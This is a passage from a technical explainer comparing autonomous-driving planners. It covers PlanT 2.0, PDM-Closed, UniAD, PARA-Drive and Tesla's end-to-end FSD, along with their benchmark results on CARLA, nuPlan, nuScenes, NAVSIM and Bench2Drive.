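In one test, researchers moved roadworks from the car's lane into the opposite lane, and PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around them as if they were in the car's lane. When the researchers deleted the cones but left the warning sign in the road, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive straight on. It had learned a fixed manoeuvre for whenever it detected cones, but not that any object in the lane blocks the way.

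PlanT 2.0's planned speed also depended on the car's own heading. The group placed the car behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic that made overtaking unsafe, and gradually rotated the car. At about 10–15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. In the training data, the expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so a rotated car nearly always had a clear road ahead.

In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. PlanT 2.0 recognised the arrangement of parked cars and slowed down before any of them moved. But when the researchers placed its car less than 6 metres from the parked car, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h. The expert had never been that close before the other car pulled out, so the planner had no example to copy.

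Gerstenecker and colleagues describe eight problems, and only one comes mainly from a missing kind of object. On some rural roads, a fence leaves little room to avoid oncoming vehicles that cut into the lane. The expert accounts for the fence, but PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit it because its object list does not include fences. Most of the other problems come from the demonstrations, so better perception would not fix them. The group expects sensor-based networks trained on the same demonstrations to have similar biases, but did not test any.

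### Eight planners in one simulator

Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, ran eight planners in CARLA under the same rules. The privileged planners PlanT 2.0, PDM-Lite and CaRL did best on full routes. PDM-Lite plans a route along the lanes and brakes when it predicts a collision. CaRL learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on completing the route, and its input is an exact image of the scene from above rather than an object list. The best sensor-based system was TF++, a successor to TransFuser that uses a front camera and lidar.

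| Test | PlanT 2.0 | CaRL | PDM-Lite | TF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 Routes | 89.6 | 72.4 | 86.4 | 66.4 |
| Town05, long routes | 56.1 | 73.5 | 50.7 | 55.3 |
| Town05, short routes | 84.1 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 90.2 |
| Longest6 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the four route sets | 75.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 53.6 |
| Mean of the individual traffic scenarios | 53.0 | 42.8 | 53.1 | 55.9 |

Most of TF++'s deficit on full routes comes from Longest6, where it completed only 4.6% of the average route. Without Longest6, its mean is 70.6, compared with 76.6 for both PlanT 2.0 and CaRL and 74.7 for PDM-Lite. The Longest6 result may not be typical of TF++. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that TF++ completed 70% of the average route on the updated version of the benchmark, although its driving score was still only 23.

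TF++ had the highest mean on the individual scenarios, which each test one situation, such as a turn at a junction. Atasever and colleagues conclude that exact information helps most on long drives, where errors build up. The results on the long routes in Town05 don't fit this explanation well, because TF++ scored higher than PDM-Lite there and nearly as high as PlanT 2.0.

Two other planners with exact information did far worse than TF++ on full routes. Diffusion Planner scored 27.6, and a prediction network called MTR combined with an optimiser scored 20.4. Both networks had trained on recordings of real traffic and not in CARLA, so the roads and driving behaviour also differed from their training data.

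### Rules against learning on nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark builds its scenarios from 1,300 hours of real driving and treats the object list and map as exact. A planner made mostly of hand-written rules won the benchmark's 2023 planning competition. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the planner's core, PDM-Closed.

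PDM-Closed starts from the Intelligent Driver Model, an older formula for following another car:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the safety margin and a the acceleration limit. The exponent δ sets how sharply the acceleration falls off near the target speed. If a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, v₀ = 15 m/s and s* = 12 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 m accelerates at 1 − 0.20 − 0.36 = 0.44 m/s². With a gap of 10 m, the acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 1.44 = −0.64 m/s², so the car slows down.

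PDM-Closed applies the formula with five target speeds along each of three paths, one in the centre of the lane and one a metre to either side, which gives 15 candidate trajectories. It simulates four seconds of each, assuming that all other road users keep their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

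On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 92 when they reacted to the car. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72, slightly less than the plain Intelligent Driver Model's 76 and 77.

The competition entry also contained a learned network, added to raise the open-loop score. It changed only the part of the trajectory beyond two seconds, which nuPlan's controller ignores. A related network, PDM-Open, had the best open-loop score in the study even though it received no information about other road users, so a good open-loop score is not evidence that a planner uses the object list. In closed-loop tests, PDM-Open scored only 50 and 54.

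One objection to PDM-Closed's result is that the planner scores its candidates with a close copy of nuPlan's metric. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested textbook planners with independent scoring rules. The best of them scored 90.0 and 90.4 on Val14, so copying the metric explains little of the lead that rule-based planners had in 2023.

Learned planners have since caught up on Val14. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) collected the table's results in *Mosaic*, except those for CaRL, which come from Look. interPlan is a set of 80 harder scenarios, with jaywalkers and parked vehicles in the way.

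| Planner | Method | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | Rules and learning | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Mosaic takes one trajectory from PDM-Closed and one from a version of FlowDrive, rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds, and follows the better of those left. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive each caused 25 collisions when driving alone, while Mosaic caused 16.

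Val14 scores now do little to distinguish good planners. When *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave PDM-Closed the true future movements of all other road users, the planner's score rose only from 92.8 to 93.8.

Rule-based planners still do well in unfamiliar situations. In roadworks scenes taken from dashcam videos, *Dash2Sim* (2026) found that PDM-Closed beat purely learned planners by 20–35 points, though a hybrid of learning and rules did best. PDM-Closed scores poorly on some tests of rare situations, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) points out that this is partly because its set of paths is fixed. A planner that can move only a metre from the centre of its lane can't drive around a parked lorry, however good its object list is.

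### Exact information or a compact format

PlanT 2.0's input is compact and free of perception errors, and both advantages could contribute to the gap between it and TF++ in CARLA. Only the compact format would carry over to a real car.

To separate the effect of the list format from that of exact information, researchers would have to change one at a time. PlanT's results table comes close to this. Replacing exact information with sensor data lowered the score by 24 points for the list and 30 for the denser format. Replacing the list with the denser format lowered it by 4 points with exact information and 10 with sensor data. Most of PlanT's advantage therefore seems to come from the exact information. CaRL's result supports this, since CaRL nearly matched PlanT 2.0 without a list.

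Part of the 24-point drop comes from the perception module's limited view rather than from detection errors. PlanT's module covered only the area in front of the car and 16 metres to each side, while the exact list covered 30 metres in all directions. Removing the vehicles behind the car from the exact list lowered PlanT's score by 8.5 points, and narrowing PlanCNN's side view from 30 to 19 metres lowered its score by 10.8. If these losses add up, the limited view accounts for about 19 of the 24 points, and a car with more sensors could avoid most of the drop. This is a rough estimate, because the second figure comes from a different network and all the scores vary between runs.

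Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, measured more directly how detection errors affect planners. They gave the same planners either the true objects within the cameras' view or the output of a real detector, in a closed-loop simulation based on a 13-kilometre drive. PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of the test events with the true objects and in 71.4–82.4% with detected ones, depending on the detector. Diffusion Planner succeeded in 56.8% with the true objects and 48.0–60.7% with detected ones, so its own planning errors mattered more than the detector's errors.

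PDM-Closed still succeeded in 71.4% of events when it used the worst detector, which found almost nothing (its mean average precision was 0.03 out of 1). Many of the events evidently required little knowledge of other vehicles, and detection errors would cause more failures in a test made up of difficult encounters.

Training accounts for another part of the gap between privileged and sensor-based systems. TF++ learned by imitating PDM-Lite, which reacts to road users that TF++'s sensors can't detect, so TF++ had to learn to brake for no visible reason. Nguyen and colleagues changed PDM-Lite so that it ignored road users outside the cameras' view and relied less on exact speeds. PDM-Lite still scored 73 on the updated Longest6, but TF++ improved from 22.5 to 34.1 when it learned from the new demonstrations. With a revised network, more data and additional sensors, its successor TFv6 reached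 62. Systems that drive from sensor data can therefore close much of the original 50-point gap.

Look's study kept the perception part of UniAD and replaced only the planner. UniAD is a network trained end to end, and its own planner uses learned features. The sixteen textbook planners that replaced it instead used the objects, predicted paths and road areas from UniAD's perception. In HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic camera images, nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's own.

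The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, so UniAD's readable outputs must have contained enough information to avoid those crashes. But the study changed both the planning method and the input, so it doesn't show that a list is a better input than learned features. A learned sensor-based model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

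None of these studies trained the same planner once on a perception network's object list and once on that network's learned features. That experiment would measure the value of the compact format on its own. Renz and colleagues came closest when they compared PlanT with TransFuser, because PlanT's perception module was based on TransFuser. PlanT scored 10 points higher, but the two planners also differed in design, and each score varied by more than 5 points between evaluations.

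## UniAD and PARA-Drive: modules joined by learned features

While developing a system called PARA-Drive in 2024, a group at NVIDIA compared two kinds of input to a planner, boxes and learned features. They started from UniAD, a 2023 research network that keeps the modules of a classical pipeline but passes learned features between them, so it can be trained end to end.

### The street scene in UniAD

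*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes UniAD. In the street scene with the cyclist and the van, UniAD would first convert images from cameras all around the car into bird's-eye-view features. These form a grid that represents the ground from above, with a vector of learned numbers in each cell. A typical grid has 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, so it holds 40,000 vectors, compared with four records in the object list.

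The tracking module extracts objects from the grid with queries. A query is a vector that collects information through attention, like the extra token in PlanT. Some queries detect new objects, and others follow objects from earlier frames until the objects have been out of view for some time. The module can decode the cyclist's query into a box and a class for an engineer to read, but the next module receives the vector itself. Unlike Uber's software, this design has no step that erases an object's history when its most likely class changes.

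A mapping module has its own queries for lanes, dividers and crossings, which it infers from the images instead of reading from a stored map. The motion forecasting module then combines each object's query with those of the other objects and the road, and with the grid features around the object's predicted destination. It outputs several possible paths for each object. The van blocking the cyclist's way can therefore change the cyclist's vector, although the object list had no field for this relation. One extra query represents UniAD's own car and goes through the same steps.

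The occupancy module predicts which grid cells each object will cover in the near future. The planner takes the car's own query, adds a command (turn left, turn right or keep forward), applies attention to the grid once more and outputs a path for the next three seconds. Finally, an optimiser adjusts this path to minimise

λ₁ × (distance from the network's path) + λ₂ × (closeness to cells with predicted obstacles),

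where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developers choose. The optimiser runs only when the car drives and plays no part in training.

UniAD still makes a yes-or-no decision about each object, because tracking passes on only the queries it classifies as valid. It might drop the child with a score of 0.30. But the planner also has direct access to the grid, where evidence of the child may remain. Hu and colleagues show a case in which the planned path stayed reasonable even though tracking had missed objects. They picked this example because it was promising. They also report that UniAD fails mainly in rare situations, such as encounters with large trucks and trailers.

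### Which modules help UniAD plan

Hu and colleagues tested UniAD open-loop on recordings from the nuScenes dataset. They measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and checked whether the planned path would have hit anything in the recording. The table gives averages over three seconds.

| Modules | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
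| All five, side by side on shared features | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, planner | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| All five, passing features forward | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Adding tracking, mapping and motion forecasting to the planner cut the path error by 10%. Adding occupancy prediction then cut collisions by 40%. Hu and colleagues conclude that safe planning needs both motion forecasting and occupancy prediction.

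The network with all five tasks side by side did worse than the planner alone. This suggests that training the tasks together is not enough, and that the benefit comes from passing features from one module to the next. PARA-Drive's results suggest the opposite.

### Boxes against learned features

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) rebuilt UniAD so that they could remove modules, rearrange the connections and change what each module passes on. They also used nuScenes, but scored the results more strictly.

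Removing two parts of UniAD, the final optimiser and the link from mapping to motion forecasting, reduced the path error from 0.83 to 0.53 metres and the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13%. The map queries were noisy, and the optimiser often produced zigzag paths near groups of objects. The optimiser's cost function also has a term for obstacles but none for the kerb. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the optimiser reduced collisions with other road users from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate at which paths hit the edge of the road from 1.7% to 7.8%.

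To compare boxes with learned features, Weng and colleagues removed the planner's access to the bird's-eye-view grid in the improved network, which left it with only the command. They then gave the planner one module's output at a time, either in a compact form that an engineer can read or as the module's learned queries.

| Planner's input besides the command | Collision rate, average | Collision rate at 3 s | Path error, average | Path error at 3 s |
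|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's-eye-view features and motion queries | 0.13% | 0.51% | 0.53 m | 1.07 m |
| Nothing | 5.88% | 7.91% | 4.66 m | 7.61 m |
| Motion module: boxes | 0.97% | 3.94% | 1.10 m | 2.53 m |
| Motion module: queries | 0.14% | 0.46% | 0.54 m | 1.09 m |
| Mapping: labelled map from above | 1.22% | 3.44% | 1.59 m | 2.63 m |
| Mapping: queries | 0.20% | 0.65% | 0.58 m | 1.15 m |
| Occupancy: grid of occupied cells | 1.85% | 4.84% | 3.26 m | 5.41 m |
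| Occupancy: queries | 0.38% | 1.00% | 0.78 m | 1.47 m |

The planner's collision rate was seven times as high with boxes as with queries from the same module, and its path error was twice as high. Neither version had any collisions at one second, and most of the gap appeared by three seconds. The planner did almost as well with the queries alone as with the full network, so in this test the queries kept almost everything the planner needed.

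The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the queries contain much more than their names suggest. A planner with only the mapping queries had no object records, yet its collision rate was about a fifth of the rate with boxes. All the queries draw on the same grid, so they can pick up information about anything in it, probably including the car's own speed, which the network can estimate from successive images. A planner with only a command has no information about the car's speed, which would explain much of its 4.66-metre error.

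Autoware's planner receives the object list, a map and the car's speed. Weng and colleagues report no test of that combination. Their experiment is good evidence that boxes alone are a poor input for a learned planner, but it doesn't show how much learned features would help a planner that already receives all three inputs.

### Object detection as a training aid

When the planner kept its access to the grid, adding outputs from other modules made little difference. Weng and colleagues therefore disconnected the planner from the other modules, leaving it with only the bird's-eye-view features, but still trained all the modules together on the shared grid. The collision rate was 0.20% and the path error 0.57 metres, both still lower than UniAD's.

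The other tasks remained necessary during training. Without either motion forecasting or occupancy, collisions tripled and the path error rose by almost half. Without mapping, collisions and path error stayed about the same, but the planned path was in the wrong lane 3.0% of the time instead of 1.2%. Training the model to locate objects and lanes apparently puts information into the grid that training on recorded paths alone would not.

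This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' result, in which side-by-side training was the worst option. The two networks differ in several details, and neither paper shows which one explains the conflicting results, so it is unclear when training the tasks together helps a planner.

PARA-Drive uses the side-by-side arrangement. After training, a developer can switch off every module except the planner and the part that computes the grid, which makes the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. The other modules can run at a lower rate, or only when someone wants to inspect their output.

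The object list is then less useful to an investigator than in a classical pipeline. PARA-Drive's planner never receives the list, so it may brake for something the detector missed, or fail to brake for something the detector found. The list partly indicates what the shared features contain, but it does not record what the planner used.

A learned input can also be short. According to *BEVCast* (2026), a later planner called SSR compresses the grid into 16 vectors in a way that depends on the navigation command. An object list might have about that many entries on a busy street.

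### Scoring rules and rankings

Weng and colleagues report that PARA-Drive had up to 28.8% lower path error and 43.3% fewer collisions than earlier systems. Both figures match the comparison with VAD, another 2023 network that passes on learned features for objects and map elements. PARA-Drive's path error was 0.56 metres, compared with 0.78 for VAD, and its collision rate was 0.17%, compared with 0.30%. In turns and lane changes, however, PARA-Drive's collision rate was 0.14%, close to UniAD's 0.15%.

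The scores depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. UniAD's three-second score is the error at three seconds, while VAD's is the average of the errors at every half-second up to then. Their published path errors, 0.72 metres for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, therefore aren't directly comparable. In one of Weng and colleagues' calculations, VAD's errors at the six half-second marks were 0.28, 0.54, 0.82, 1.15, 1.53 and 1.98 metres, so its three-second score is 1.98 by UniAD's method and 1.05 by its own.

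Under UniAD's rules, VAD and a retrained UniAD had nearly the same path error, at 1.07 and 1.08 metres. VAD had the lower collision rate in the published results (0.21%, against 0.31% for UniAD), but UniAD's was lower when both were scored under UniAD's rules (0.27%, against 0.38% for VAD).

UniAD's rules also left out pedestrians. Including them raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.08% to 0.40% and put VAD ahead again, at 0.30%. In turns and lane changes, UniAD still had the lower rate, 0.15% against VAD's 0.34%.

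Under the old rules, even the human driver's recorded path counted as a collision in 0.38% of cases. The rules did not account for the car's heading and divided the ground into half-metre cells, so a car waiting close behind another could appear to touch it. Weng and colleagues corrected both faults, and the false collisions disappeared.

### A planner without cameras

AD-MLP is a simple network with no perception. Its inputs are the car's recent path and current motion, such as speed and acceleration. Under the corrected rules, it had a path error of 0.56 metres, the same as PARA-Drive's and well below UniAD's 0.83. Its overall collision rate was half UniAD's. In this comparison, neither PARA-Drive nor UniAD received the car's motion as a direct input, which gave AD-MLP an advantage.

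In the 686 test moments with a turn or lane change, however, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94% and UniAD's was 0.15%. At the three-second mark, these rates correspond to about 25 collisions for AD-MLP and 5 for UniAD. The sample is small, but we should expect a planner that can't detect other cars to hit more of them.

Li and colleagues explain that such a planner can do so well on average because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and continuing as before is usually close to what the human driver did. A rule of going straight at the current speed had a path error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD when it received no information about the car's own motion.

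They also tested how much VAD relied on its cameras. Replacing every image with a blank one reduced its detection score to zero but raised its path error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed in the input, with the images unchanged, raised the path error to 3.19 metres. VAD had learned to plan mainly from the car's own motion. The cameras were still of some use, since the blank images raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%.

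Perception helps more in turns. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to a simple planner that used bird's-eye-view features, the planner's average path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, and its average collision rate rose too. In turns, however, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. This improvement doesn't show in the averages because turns make up only 13% of the test data. The module tests on UniAD and PARA-Drive rely on similar averages, so they could miss similar effects.

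The nuScenes test also gives the planner part of the answer, through a command that researchers derive from the human driver's future path.

### NAVSIM: harder scenes

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, removed the easy scenes from a large set of real recordings. In the full set, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100. In the filtered set it scored about 21, while the human driver scored 95. NAVSIM carries out the planned path for four seconds while all other road users follow their recorded paths. Each scene gets the score

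NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if it leaves the road. EP measures progress, TTC (time to collision) checks for near misses, and C measures comfort. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and commits no faults scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92, but the same car would score 0 if it caused a collision.

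A network that received only the car's motion and a navigation command scored 65.6. UniAD scored 83.4, and PARA-Drive and TransFuser both scored 84.0. Three training runs of TransFuser ranged from 83.3 to 84.4, so the three systems are effectively tied, and the arrangement of the modules made no measurable difference on this test. PARA-Drive was trained on 80 graphics processors for three days, while TransFuser was trained on one processor for one day.

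Removing object detection from TransFuser's training also had no effect on its score, while removing the task of labelling the road layout lowered it to 81.6. These results support training on perception tasks less strongly than PARA-Drive's did. The planner in *GGDriver* (2026) uses no perception tasks and scores 94.2, close to the human's 94.8. It examines image patches along the paths it is considering, and scored only 83.2 with the same number of randomly chosen patches. Choosing which patches to examine can evidently replace much of what the perception tasks contribute, at least over four seconds of driving.

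### Bench2Drive: closed-loop results

In NAVSIM, the other road users never react to the car, and the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes. The benchmark that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) present in *Bench2Drive* tests both, on 220 short routes in CARLA. The table combines scores from the Bench2Drive leaderboard with two, for SimLingo and SparseDriveV2, that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*

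| System | Main input to the planning step | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | The car's own motion | 18.1 |
| VAD | Learned features for objects and map elements | 42.4 |
| UniAD | Bird's-eye-view features and the car's own query | 45.8 |
| DriveTransformer | Learned queries for each task | 63.5 |
| TF++ | Grid features from camera and lidar | 84.2 |
| SimLingo | Camera features in a language model | 86.0 |
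| SparseDriveV2 | Learned features for objects and map elements | 89.2 |

AD-MLP comes last, despite its low path error on nuScenes. UniAD completed only 16% of the routes without a violation. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that UniAD scored 0 on CARLA's much longer official routes. PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 there with an exact object list. UniAD's perception is probably not the only cause of its low scores, since Look's textbook planners often drove better than UniAD's own planner when they used UniAD's readable outputs.

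Wang and colleagues found almost no link between path error and driving score. Among seven systems, UniAD had the lowest path error and the second-lowest driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower path error always went with better driving. With so few systems, this result could easily be due to chance. NAVSIM scores predicted driving scores much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. These systems also differ in their sensors and training data, and a single system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

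Systems that use learned features can score much higher than UniAD and VAD, so the low scores of those two are not evidence against learned features in general. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes a system that, like VAD, gives its planner learned features for objects and map elements, and also trains on detection, mapping and motion forecasting. It scores more than twice as high as VAD. One difference is that it combines 1,024 possible paths with 256 speed profiles and scores the combinations, rather than computing a single path directly. SimLingo scores nearly as high without separate detection and mapping modules, so several kinds of learned input can work well in this simulator.

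A more detailed input can also make a planner worse. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) studied closed-loop driving and found that high-resolution bird's-eye-view features help perception but make the planner overfit, meaning that it learns details of its training drives that don't carry over to new ones. A coarser input gives it fewer such details to learn.

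## Tesla: removing the object interface

UniAD passes learned features between its modules, but its tracking module still selects which objects to pass on. Tesla has removed that step from the cars it sells. Its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses one network to turn camera video into steering and acceleration, so it is end-to-end in both training and design.

### From separate modules to one network

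Tesla's earlier perception system resembled the first half of UniAD. According to Deep Data Mining Learning's *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage*, it combined the camera images into bird's-eye-view features and decoded them into separate outputs for objects, traffic controls and lanes. An occupancy network predicted which parts of the space around the car were free. Understanding AI reports that Tesla replaced its old code with the new design around 2023.

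Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained the reasons for removing the object interface in a recorded talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). The network takes in video from seven or eight cameras, the route, the car's speed and other motion data, and sound. It outputs the next steering and acceleration commands 36 times a second. Each car runs a copy of the network on each of two chips and compares their outputs. This protects against a failed chip but not against a mistake in the network, because both copies would make it.

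### The puddle

Elluswamy's first reason is that human preferences are hard to write as code. A car travelling at 15 metres per second can stop in 56 metres by braking at 2 metres per second squared, or in 28 metres by braking twice as hard. Both may be safe, but passengers prefer one or the other depending on the situation.

His main example is a Tesla that meets a large puddle on a two-way road and drives around it through the oncoming lane. To make this choice from an object list, a planner would need a record for the puddle, with its width and some estimate of its depth. It would also need a measure of how far ahead the cameras can see. If the detour takes four seconds at 10 metres per second and oncoming cars travel at 15, the gap closes at 25 metres per second, so the planner needs 100 metres of clear road. An object list with no oncoming car on it is the same whether the cameras can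 see 60 metres ahead or 200. Autoware's planner could distinguish the two cases, but only because it receives a separate grid of hidden areas.

Even with all these fields, someone would have to weigh a soaking against a small risk of a head-on crash. Elluswamy is right that such weights are hard to choose by hand. But a planner that takes an object list as input can learn them, as PlanT learned from its expert, so the argument applies only to hand-written cost functions.

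### The chickens and the geese

The second reason is that the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined and loses information, including how uncertain a measurement was. Elluswamy illustrates this problem with two videos. In one, a Tesla waits for some chickens to cross the road, including a straggler. In the other, an empty Tesla driving to its owner meets geese standing in the road, backs up and drives around them. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he says that the movement of the birds' legs shows whether they intend to cross, and asks whether a modular system should have a "chicken leg detector".

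An object list with a class for birds and a speed for each track would separate the walking chickens from the standing geese. The straggler is harder to separate because its speed is zero when it pauses, like a goose's. The list would need fields for its posture, its leg movements and the group it is following. An engineer would have to think of each field first, as with the pedestrian's wave in the street scene.

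This is a stronger argument against the object list than the puddle example, since no planner, learned or hand-written, can recover what perception leaves out. However, it supports passing learned features between modules as much as it does a single network. Elluswamy accepts that modules can pass probabilities to each other but doubts that this works well in practice. The forecasters that stayed overconfident after receiving covariances are some evidence for his doubt.

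The videos don't show that Tesla's network uses the birds' leg movements. It may have learned to wait for birds that were recently walking and drive around those that weren't. An object list with tracks would also allow this. Tesla could test whether the legs matter by altering them in the video and rerunning the network, but Elluswamy describes no such test.

### Training from the controls

Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy also says that gradients, the signals that adjust a network in training, flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs. So if the car brakes late for a cyclist, training can adjust how the network processes the image as well as how the car brakes.

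This is an advantage over a list with thresholds, but UniAD has it too, even though it uses modules. The error at the controls also provides little information for training, because it compares only two numbers at each step, whereas a labelled image gives a position and size for every object in it. PARA-Drive's planner depended on other tasks during training, and Tesla likewise trains its network to produce outputs other than the controls.

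Elluswamy also argues that a single network takes the same time for every decision, while the running time of branching code varies. Consistent timing matters for a car that needs a new command every 28 milliseconds. But a chain of fixed-size networks would also take the same time for every decision.

### Two billion inputs and two outputs

The first problem Elluswamy names is the size of the input. He assumes that the network needs about 30 seconds of history, for example to remember who reached a stop sign first. Eight five-megapixel cameras at 36 frames a second record 43 billion pixels in that time. He estimates that this comes to roughly two billion tokens, depending on how one divides the video, and the network must reduce them to two outputs.

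Training can teach the network to respond to a false cause. In a second talk with the same title, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026), Elluswamy gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking.

A simplified calculation shows why a larger input makes this more likely. If the driver brakes in half of 20 training clips, and each input is high or low at random in each clip, a given irrelevant input has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching the braking in all 20. About 1,900 of the video's two billion inputs would match by accident. An object list with 50 objects, 20 fields each and ten updates a second contains 300,000 numbers over the same 30 seconds, so the expected number of accidental matches is 0.3. With 40 clips, the expected number for the video falls to 0.002.

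Real inputs are not independent, and a network can combine them in many ways, so it needs far more than 40 clips. The supplier Mobileye bases a formal argument for separate modules on the number of samples needed. But more clips of the same kind don't remove a false cause that holds throughout the data. A network can also learn false causes from a short input. PlanT 2.0 received an exact object list and still learned to set its car's speed based on the car's heading.

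Tesla deals with this by selecting its data. Elluswamy says that Tesla customers' cars can produce 500 years of driving a day, far more than the company could store, and that most of it is uneventful. The cars select clips using hand-set triggers, small networks that detect particular situations, or comparisons between the model's predictions and what happened. These comparisons can find cases that engineers did not think to look for.

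Elluswamy credits this data for a Tesla's response when a car ahead lost control on a highway, hit the barrier and bounced back. The Tesla was braking at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car reached the barrier. Cruise's planner, by contrast, did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian beside it. However, one cue Elluswamy mentions is that the car was turning faster than a lane change requires, and an object list could include a turning rate.

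### What the extra outputs can explain

A single network is also harder to debug, which Elluswamy says is why Tesla originally used modules. To compensate, engineers can have the same network predict objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and occupied space, or explain a decision in words. The network can also build a three-dimensional model of the scene that an engineer can view from any angle. If the car parks too close to another, the engineer can check whether the model shows the other car in the wrong place.

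These auxiliary outputs resemble an object list, but, as in PARA-Drive, the network can make driving decisions without using them. Elluswamy says that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions", and that engineers can attach the other outputs in training and detach them on the road. So if the car displays a pedestrian correctly, the network's features contain information about that pedestrian, but the steering or braking may not have depended on it.

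Elluswamy goes too far when he says that such outputs help guarantee the system's safety. They are useful for finding faults, but the NTSB could draw firmer conclusions in the Uber case because the logged class and path were the planner's actual input. To get similar evidence from Tesla's network, an engineer would have to remove the pedestrian from the video and check whether the car still brakes.

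### A learned simulator

Elluswamy says evaluation is the hardest of the three problems. A network can predict recorded driving very well and still drive badly, as AD-MLP did, and a random sample of drives contains few difficult moments.

Tesla trained a second network as a simulator. It takes recent video and a steering or pedal command, and generates the next video frames from all eight cameras. The driving network uses those frames to choose its next command, the simulator generates the result, and this loop can continue for up to several minutes. Any recorded driving, including bad driving, is useful for training the simulator, because it has to predict what follows from a mistake.

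Engineers can use the simulator to rerun old failures. In one, a Tesla passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver took over. A newer network left more room in the simulated version. Engineers can also change a recording, for example by making a car in the next lane cut in. This would take much more work with conventional simulated images.

The simulator also has faults. In the rerun with the dog walker, a stop sign from the original scene was missing. Elluswamy says the omission was unimportant there, but a missing stop sign would ruin a test of whether the car stops. He also says both networks can train on the same recordings, so both may handle events that are rare in those recordings poorly. It helps that Tesla gives the simulator some information that the driving network lacks and checks the two separately. Elluswamy's talks don't include the more important figure,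 which is how often a simulated failure or success matches the real one.

### Wayve

Wayve, a British company that Alex Kendall started in 2017, also trains a single network for the whole driving task. Unlike Tesla, it doesn't make cars. It sells its software to carmakers such as Nissan, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Kendall's argument for a single network is partly commercial. Wayve could not afford to build a separate network for each customer's application, so it needs one that generalises and adapts quickly.

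Wayve argues that a single network is easier to adapt to new cities. Elluswamy makes a similar claim for Tesla, saying that its software had trained on no Chinese data when it was first released in China. This is impressive if the software drove well there, but it is little evidence about object lists, because a car's position and speed mean the same in Shanghai as in Austin. A modular system's hand-tuned rules and maps are more likely to be the parts that transfer badly. Waymo executive Thirumalai told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried similar tools and found that "pure end-to-end systems" did not meet its safety bar.

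### Driverless miles and supervised miles

Most cars with FSD still require a driver to watch the road. Tesla's Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, and by November 2026 it offered rides without them in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Tesla reported one million unsupervised miles on 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July, as James (2026) writes in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

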